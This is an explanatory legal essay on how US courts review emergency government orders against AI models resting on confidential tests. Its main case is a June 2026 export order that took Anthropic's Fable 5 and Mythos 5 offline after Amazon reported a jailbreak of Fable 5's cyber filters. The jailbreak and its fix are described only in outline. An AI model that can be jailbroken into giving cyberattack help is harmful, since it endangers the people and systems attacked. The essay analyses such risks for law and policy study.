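# Emergency government action against AI systems on confidential evaluations: the evidence required and how courts review it

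## Evidence, proof and court review: the terms of the question

Governments have long had powers to take a dangerous product out of use at once and hear its maker's objections later. In June 2026 the US government applied this approach to artificial intelligence with an order against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Evidence is the hard part of such a case, because what officials know about a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) may come from a confidential evaluation. This is a test whose methods or results are classified, or are commercial secrets that the developer shares only with the government. Nobody outside can then check the finding before the order takes effect. No court has yet ruled on the suspension of a frontier model based on such results, so arguments about what the law requires have to draw on older cases about other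 things.

Suppose an agency holds a secret test report on an AI model that millions of people already use. According to the testers, the model will help a novice make a nerve agent once they have found the right jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). The agency orders the developer to take the model offline tonight. The developer, which has seen only a one-line summary, replies that the report is wrong.

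### Four questions in one dispute

An invented statute illustrates these terms: "The Secretary may suspend an AI model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it poses an imminent danger to life." The statute gives the Secretary the power to suspend a model. The fact required to use that power is an imminent danger to life. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is the standard of proof, meaning how convinced the Secretary must be of that fact. The statute does not set the standard of review, which is how closely a court checks the decision afterwards, so general law must supply it.

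People who argue about emergency orders easily confuse these questions, but the answer to one does not settle the others. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. If Congress has given the Secretary power only over exports, even a flawless report does not authorise a domestic shutdown. A Secretary who clearly has the power to suspend a system can still lose in court if the danger proved is serious but years away. American judges also treat the issues separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* says that a court generally considers whether the action was lawful, whether the agency adequately supported its facts and choices, and whether it followed the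 required procedure.

### How sure the official must be

The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) describes the hierarchy of American standards of proof, which courts developed largely for police work and criminal trials. The percentages below come from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016), a survey in which 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, assigned a percentage to each standard.

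| Standard of proof | What it demands | Judges' average |
|---|---|---|
| Hunch | A feeling with no particular facts behind it; never enough | not asked |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that the official can state, and sensible inferences from them | 42% |
| Reasonable grounds | An objective basis that another sensible person would recognise | not asked |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, on everything known at the time | 50% |
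| More likely than not ("preponderance") | Anything above an even chance | 54% |
| Clear and convincing | The fact is highly probable | 73% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The decision-maker is firmly convinced | 90% |

"Reasonable grounds" has no fixed rank among American standards of proof, and its meaning depends largely on the verb that follows. The Supreme Court has described the substance of probable cause as a reasonable ground for belief, so "reasonable grounds to *believe*" is close to probable cause. "Reasonable grounds to *suspect*" is a lower standard, close to reasonable suspicion.

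The judges disagreed most about the lowest standards of proof, and an emergency power is likely to use one of these. The standard deviation was 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion and 16.6 for probable cause, against 5.4 for "more likely than not". On average, the judges also placed probable cause within five points of "more likely than not", although in law an officer can have probable cause for a belief that is probably false. The figures are rough because the judges were a convenience sample from training conferences.

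The standard of proof is likely to sit there because it reflects how much risk of error a society will accept, and some errors do more harm than others. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous model stays online, and *C* the loss from suspending a harmless one. Suspension has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *C*, the official should suspend the model at any probability above 10 percent. The same reasoning sets a higher threshold in a criminal trial, where people most want to avoid convicting the innocent.

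But if *L* is 999 times *C*, the threshold falls to a tenth of one percent, and the official may act on almost no evidence. The legal standards rule this out, at least in police cases, because the Supreme Court has held that a hunch cannot justify even a brief stop. An officer needs "specific and articulable facts", so the kind of evidence matters as well as the probability. A second difficulty in the AI case is that the official's estimates of *L* and *p* may come from the same unchecked report.

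Legislatures choose the standard of proof within constitutional limits, and they set different standards for the same kind of government action. The Institute for Justice's *Standard of Proof* compares American laws that let the government take property it links to crime. Massachusetts requires only probable cause, while twelve states and the District of Columbia require clear and convincing evidence for at least some kinds of property.

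### How closely an American court checks

Once the official has acted, courts apply a different set of standards. Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, in title 5 of the U.S. Code (2014), contains the general standards of review for federal agencies.

The most common standard of review is "arbitrary and capricious", under which the agency must have examined the relevant evidence and rationally explained its choice. An agency fails if it ignored an important aspect of the problem or if its explanation contradicts the evidence before it. Courts also expect the agency to state the essential facts and give more than a bare conclusion, and they judge the decision only on the grounds the agency gave.

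"Substantial evidence" review requires less evidence than its name suggests. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that it requires more than a "mere scintilla", but only as much as "a reasonable mind might accept" as enough to support the finding. Under the immigration statute in that case, a finding stands unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite conclusion.

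The third possibility is *de novo* review, in which the judge decides the point afresh without giving the agency's answer any binding weight. Section 706 allows for a fresh trial of the facts, but only where the facts are "subject to trial de novo".

An agency that issues an order overnight holds no formal hearing. Section 706 limits substantial-evidence review to formal proceedings and hearings that a statute requires on the record, so without some special statute the developer in the example would get arbitrary-and-capricious review. The court would apply that review on top of a low standard of proof, since the Secretary needed only reasonable grounds to believe in the danger. The court asks whether the Secretary could rationally have found the grounds reasonable, not whether the danger is real or whether the judge would have found them reasonable. An order can therefore meet both standards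 even if the judge thinks the model is probably safe.

### Law, fact and *Loper Bright*

Deference is the weight that a court gives to the executive's judgment because of its expertise or constitutional role. In the United States it extended to the meaning of statutes under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

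The ruling did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings. The majority noted that section 706 "does mandate" deferential review of factfinding and policymaking, in contrast to questions of law. It added that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, for instance by using a word such as "appropriate". A court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should follow both parts of the ruling by being stricter about whether an agency acted lawfully and more lenient about its discretionary choices.

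In the example, a judge would decide afresh what "imminent" means and would defer on what the testers found. It is harder to say whether a judge would defer on how the law applies to those findings. Both sides might accept that the model answered 6 of 50 dangerous questions but disagree about whether that amounts to an "imminent danger to life", which could be treated as a question of law or of fact. The law professor Sam Bagenstos, interviewed by The American Prospect (2025), says that interpretations of law get no deference while factual or policy decisions do, but the magazine calls the line between them "reed-thin".

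Recent cases support the magazine's account. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), about the environmental review of a railway line, the Supreme Court wrote that courts review an agency's reading of a statute *de novo*. Walters, in *Janus-Faced Interpretation*, calls that sentence clearer than anything in *Loper Bright* itself. But the Court also required "substantial deference" to agencies' decisions about the scope and content of environmental reviews, as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains.

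*Urias-Orellana* went further. An immigration judge believed a Salvadoran man's account of a hitman's campaign against his family, but held that it did not amount to "persecution". The only dispute was whether the facts met the legal standard. The Supreme Court unanimously deferred on that as well, and dealt with the *Loper Bright* objection in a footnote, as The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) points out. The Court relied on the text and history of the immigration statute, so the result does not carry over automatically to a law about AI. But it does give government lawyers a reason to present a dispute as one about applying a standard to facts. A developer's lawyers have the opposite interest, because since 2024 their strongest arguments have been about the wording of the statute and their weakest about the test report.

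### A sound file and a false finding

Suppose now that the testers used a computer program to grade the model's answers, and that the program counted every long and technical answer as dangerous help. The report shows 46 dangerous answers out of 50. It is clear and internally consistent, and its authors are qualified. A chemist who read the answers would find that 44 of the 46 were useless. (Real tests go wrong in other ways too, and testers can miss a danger as well as invent one.)

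A court could review the order under what we will call the sufficiency standard or the accuracy standard. Under the sufficiency standard, the court decides whether the material before the Secretary could reasonably support the finding, without deciding whether that material is true. The order survives because a reasonable official who read that report would have been alarmed. Under the accuracy standard, the court decides whether the facts the Secretary relied on have been shown to be true, and the order falls. The results are reversed if an official acts on a one-paragraph memo with no data and the model turns out to be as dangerous as the memo suggested, because the finding is then accurate but the file is insufficient.

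"Sufficiency" and "accuracy" are labels for two tendencies. Courts use other words, and a single judgment can lean both ways. American review of agency facts leans towards sufficiency, though this is partly corrected by the rule that an agency may not ignore contrary evidence before it. If the developer had submitted the chemist's analysis before the decision, the Secretary would have had to address it. But a reviewing court normally considers only the administrative record, the file that the agency had when it decided. An emergency order closes that record before the developer knows there is anything to rebut, so the usual safeguard against a bad test fails when the government has heard from only one side.

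### Due process

The developer's other option is to invoke the Constitution, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts decide how much process is due by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process is "flexible" and weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

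Eldridge lost, but he could still have a hearing after the payments stopped, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. At the hearing, he could review the evidence and submit his own, and he would receive full back payment if he won.

The balance is the natural framework for an emergency AI order, and it gives both sides strong arguments. If the danger is real, the government has a very strong interest in speed. But the second factor favours the developer more than it favoured Eldridge. The developer can rerun a test and may be the only party outside the government able to find the fault in it, so even a few hours with a gist (a summary of secret evidence that is full enough for the affected party to answer it) might prevent a mistake. The developer's remedy is also worse. Back payment roughly covered a wrongly treated claimant's loss, whereas the Administrative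 Procedure Act does not authorise money damages. A developer that wins after four months gets its model back but may never recover the customers who left, which makes a later hearing a weaker substitute for an earlier one.

### Why courts defer on security

Courts give several reasons for trusting the executive's findings, and in national security cases these reasons tend to apply together. Officials have expertise that judges lack. Their findings are also often predictions, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are sometimes especially deferential to predictions based on scientific or technical judgment. A forecast that attackers will misuse a model is hard to disprove, particularly once the model is offline.

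Secrecy is another reason for courts to defer to officials. When a director of the Central Intelligence Agency dismissed an employee in the "interests of the United States", the Supreme Court held that the statute left the decision to the director's discretion, partly because Congress had charged the agency with protecting intelligence sources. Accountability is also a reason, because officials answer to a President, who answers to voters, and judges do not. In *Loper Bright*, the Court found the arguments from expertise and political accountability too weak to justify deference on the meaning of statutes. Those arguments still apply to questions of fact, because Congress itself has called for deference there.

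How much weight expertise, secrecy and accountability deserve in the AI case depends on details that a judge would have to ask about. The people who designed and ran the test have the expertise, and the agency that signs the order may have done neither. Secrecy is a good reason to keep a report from the public, and a judge can still read it *in camera* (in private) and *ex parte* (with only the government present). But then nobody in the room has both the knowledge and the motive to say if the grading program was broken. Secrecy also weakens accountability, because voters can't punish mistakes they don't hear about.

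## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and no judge ruled on any part of it. Much about it is public because the Commerce Department's letter leaked and people on both sides talked to reporters. It is the closest real case to the hypothetical one above, although the report that prompted it came from Amazon rather than a government laboratory.

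### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable 5 release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

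Within two days, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had identified a jailbreak of Fable 5, and its researchers notified Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

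An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Anthropic left the models up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

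Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report, Anthropic would need an individual licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", and would face criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. A foreign person is anyone, in any location, who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

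There was a written order, although some early accounts said there was none. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg the next day. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

In a second letter, dated 26 June, two weeks after the shutdown, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The requirement stayed in place for Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials may have worried mainly about who could reach the models. That would explain why Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, since it went to vetted organisations, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

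On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Two lawyers who had sued over the order for one of Anthropic's customers wrote that analysis, so it is not neutral. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

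### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar. In a post the day after the shutdown, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak of Fable 5. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or pull the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing what the jailbreak made possible as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

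Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said that the technique had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In its statement of 30 June, it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic names as tested could do the same.

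Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. The researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system ask every day. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and presumably chose her carefully, but her judgement fits the test results. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

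Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence, partly because outsiders with the report could repeat it, but it doesn't quite answer the government's worry. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, and weaker models lack those abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. If that is right, a small gap in the filters could matter on Fable 5 and be harmless elsewhere, even if the first thing to get through was trivial. Anthropic replies that it set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique got only requests of this kind past the filters. It adds that no tester had found a jailbreak that opened up a broad range of dangerous behaviour.

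Testers could look into this by trying the same technique on more dangerous requests, but none of the public accounts from the government's side describes such a test. Anthropic's first account was also incomplete, since the exploit code appears only in the later statement.

Both accounts of Anthropic's refusal agree that, before the letter, officials asked the company to take the models down and it left them up. They differ on how much officials explained. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials described hours of pleading and told Politico that the controls were a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before Friday's warning that it saw Fable 5 as a threat. In that account, Anthropic refused a demand whose basis the government hadn't shown it, although Amazon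 had already told the company about the jailbreak. Either way, a company's cooperation isn't a factor under the law that Lutnick relied on.

### The finding behind the licence requirement

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The letter is confidential and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. Lutnick's letter was broader, covering every foreign person rather than named buyers in one country.

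Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds. The first is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to goods, software and technology leaving the country. Under this section, BIS may require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in China, Russia or certain other countries. The second is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies".

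Lutnick's letter used the regulation's own words to state the finding that section 744.22(b) requires, but left out the facts that would support it. Two reports of the letter therefore seem to conflict but can both be true. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters, in a report carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said he warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Under ordinary administrative law, the missing facts would be a weakness, because courts expect more than a bare conclusion.

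"Unacceptable risk" is also an undemanding standard of proof. It specifies no probability, and the official who issues the order decides how much risk is acceptable, so a small chance of a very large harm can satisfy it.

Even so, the evidence has to bear on the finding, and a jailbreak report does so only loosely. It shows what a model will do for someone who gets past its filters, but not that a foreign intelligence service is likely to get past them. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis in the public record, which seems fair, since any intelligence service would want such a tool. The government may also have had other evidence. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, say that Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close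 to Anthropic told them that the company had cut off a telecommunications firm several weeks earlier, soon after the government asked. If that episode was part of the reason for the order, then the dispute over the jailbreak concerned only some of the government's reasons, and Anthropic had no way of knowing that.

The order barred more people than the jailbreak or the telecommunications firm can explain. A risk that concerns China and Russia is a reason to keep the model from people who might pass it to those countries, but Lutnick's letter also barred a Canadian programmer and the British government's own AI testers. Officials could argue that any foreign user might be a front and that Anthropic couldn't tell which ones were, but they would need separate evidence for that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't even explain which military-intelligence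 uses the models would serve.

### Is a prompt an export?

Both grounds also require that something be exported. Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions over the internet, and the company's computers send back answers.

Commerce applied the order to users inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country. The rule plainly covers a foreign engineer who works with the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law. But a control on the weights would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff, and Fable 5 could have stayed online for everyone else.

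For ordinary users, the Bureau's past statements count against it. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Bureau did not already have this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

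The government can respond that access may leak the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review questions this argument. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one. The Act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code helps the government more, because it calls for regulating the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction", but it doesn't settle what counts as a release.

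Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the export is instead the model's answer. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A detailed enough answer about building such a tool might then count as technology, and the user certainly receives it. Lutnick's letter doesn't fit this theory very well, since it placed the licence requirement on the models and, according to Mayer Brown, named no controlled item that they help to make.

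If only dangerous answers are exports, as this theory holds, then a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop those answers. Rozenshtein notes that the two sides disagree about whether the filters fail. The dispute over the limits of the Secretary's power would therefore become a dispute over the jailbreak report, and a judge could hardly settle it without looking at the evidence.

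### Kessler's testimony and the text of section 4817

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). He said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process BIS uses for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review.

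Under section 4817(a) of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President must run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify the emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a period for public comment, as Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) explained. Subsection (b)(1), which Lutnick cited, lets Commerce control the technologies identified under subsection (a). It expressly allows interim controls, such as informing a person that they need a licence.

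Kessler was right that Commerce may act by is-informed letter under this section, and the section doesn't require other departments to sign each letter. But the interagency process comes earlier, when the government decides whether a technology belongs in the category. If that process had never identified frontier models, or a wider class that includes them, Lutnick had no technology on which to impose an interim control under subsection (b)(1). Urgency doesn't easily excuse skipping that step, because "interim" describes the control, not the identification.

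The government could respond in two ways. It could show that the standing process had already identified advanced AI of this kind, in which case the two models needed no review of their own. Or it could give up section 4817 and rely on section 744.22(b) alone, which has no identification step. The military-intelligence finding would then have to justify a worldwide ban by itself.

Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked if BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. This is hard to assess from outside. Amazon reached officials on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, which left little time for a new evaluation. Government testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so officials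 may have had results of their own to draw on, but if those results were alarming, it is strange that nobody objected to the release. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is reporting a verdict in its own favour, and strong safeguards may still be too weak for a dangerous enough model. Even so, the verdict is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the source of its assessments.

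A month earlier, on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and the names of those who took part in them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. A court reviewing an ordinary agency order would ask much the same questions. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so secrecy alone was no reason to withhold them. Unlike a court, though, the members could not strike down the order if they got no answer.

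### What a court could have reviewed

If Anthropic had sued on the Monday after the shutdown, it probably would not have got even the arbitrary-and-capricious review that the developer in the invented example would have got under section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 4821(a), in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), the functions that officials exercise under this part of the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" certain provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. These include sections 701 to 706, the whole chapter on judicial review.

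Section 4821 removes both the sufficiency standard and the accuracy standard, so a judge applying it has no statutory basis for asking whether Amazon's report could reasonably support Lutnick's finding, let alone whether the report was right. The government may never have to produce an administrative record. Section 4821 also lifts the Administrative Procedure Act's general rules on public consultation, but the comment period in section 4817 is a separate requirement and should still apply.

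The exemption does not cover proceedings to impose civil penalties, which require notice and a formal hearing. A developer could therefore get a hearing by defying the order and waiting for the government to seek a civil penalty. Few companies would try this, because defying the order could also bring criminal penalties.

A company is left with claims that don't depend on the Administrative Procedure Act. It can argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power Congress gave it, or that it violated the Constitution. FedEx made both arguments in 2019 against export rules that it said made it liable for the contents of its customers' packages. The Commerce Department replied that the court had no jurisdiction to hear the *ultra vires* claim, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020).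 FedEx lost in that court and again on appeal in 2022. *Out of Control*, a law-journal article about a different expansion of export controls, calls court challenges in this field "relative long shots".

The argument about remote access is much weaker in an *ultra vires* claim. In an ordinary case after *Loper Bright*, the court would adopt the better reading of the statute, but an *ultra vires* plaintiff must usually show that the agency plainly broke a clear limit on its power. Harvard Law Review calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch", which may not be enough to meet that standard. The missing identification under section 4817 looks like the better argument for this kind of claim because Congress wrote that step into the statute, but it does not help against section 744.22(b).

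The constitutional claims are more open. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic could also have argued that it had too little process before the shutdown. The *Mathews* balance gives that argument some strength. The company lost its two newest products because of a demand with no details, and when it later examined the evidence, it produced a test that bears directly on the danger. Trying one vulnerability on a few other models sounds like it would take only hours. The government would reply that several companies already knew of a weakness in Fable 5, and that each hour of argument gave attackers more time to find it. Winning on this point would have got Anthropic a hearing, but not a judge's ruling on who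 was right about the jailbreak.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who were foreign persons under Lutnick's letter. In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

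Legion argued that the order went beyond three statutes, which MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) lists as the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The claim under the export statute was the natural one, while section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the Administrative Procedure Act claim. The emergency-powers statute bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 qualified. But Lutnick hadn't relied on that statute, so the argument would have mattered mainly if the government had turned to it as a fallback.

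Legion was also in a poor position to contest the evidence. It had no part in the talks between Anthropic and the government, and it could do little more than point to what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic could have rebutted the jailbreak report in court, but it was negotiating instead. It probably chose to negotiate because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, needed its models back within days, and would have had to sue the same officials who could restore them. When reporters asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". It was not avoiding litigation in general, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate designation as a supply-chain risk.

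Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, and Legion then dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), but no court answered that question.

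Federal courts decide only live disputes, so they usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. A court may still hear the case if the defendant stopped voluntarily and could easily start again, or if the act is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling. Legion could have argued either exception, because Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the requirement. But it would have had to pay to litigate after its access had been restored, and it could have won only a precedent.

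This works in an agency's favour even if the agency didn't plan it. The more valuable the model, the more the developer will give up to get it back quickly, and a quick settlement ends the customers' cases as well. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary path for sharing them before release. The President had set out that path in an executive order ten days before Lutnick's letter.

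## Classified tests and the unpublished federal review of frontier models

The US government now expects to learn what a frontier model can do through the voluntary path that Kessler mentioned. In June, a private company raised the alarm. Under the arrangements the White House made over the summer, officials would have their own test results before the public used a model. Outsiders can see very little of these arrangements, which matters for later court cases because a future emergency order would probably rest on those results.

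### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary review.

The test, a "classified benchmarking process", measures advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes after consulting other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model exceeded the threshold without seeing the tasks or knowing what the threshold is.

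The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the test as one of cyber capabilities. A model like the one in the opening example, which could help a novice make a nerve agent, might therefore not be "covered" if it was mediocre at hacking. Officials could still test it for chemical dangers, but not with this benchmark.

Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to other "trusted partners", early recipients whom the government helps choose, so the public may have to wait longer. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

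Section 3(c) of the order says that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. That is hard to dispute as a matter of policy, but the two are legally compatible because the clause limits only how officials may read that section, and Lutnick relied on export law. Anthropic couldn't have sued to enforce the clause anyway, because the order also says it creates no rights that private parties can enforce against the government. A developer could still use the clause in court, since it means that officials need a statute to compel anything.

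The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic shutdown, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. OpenAI agreed to these restrictions and may have seen some merit in them, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products overnight.

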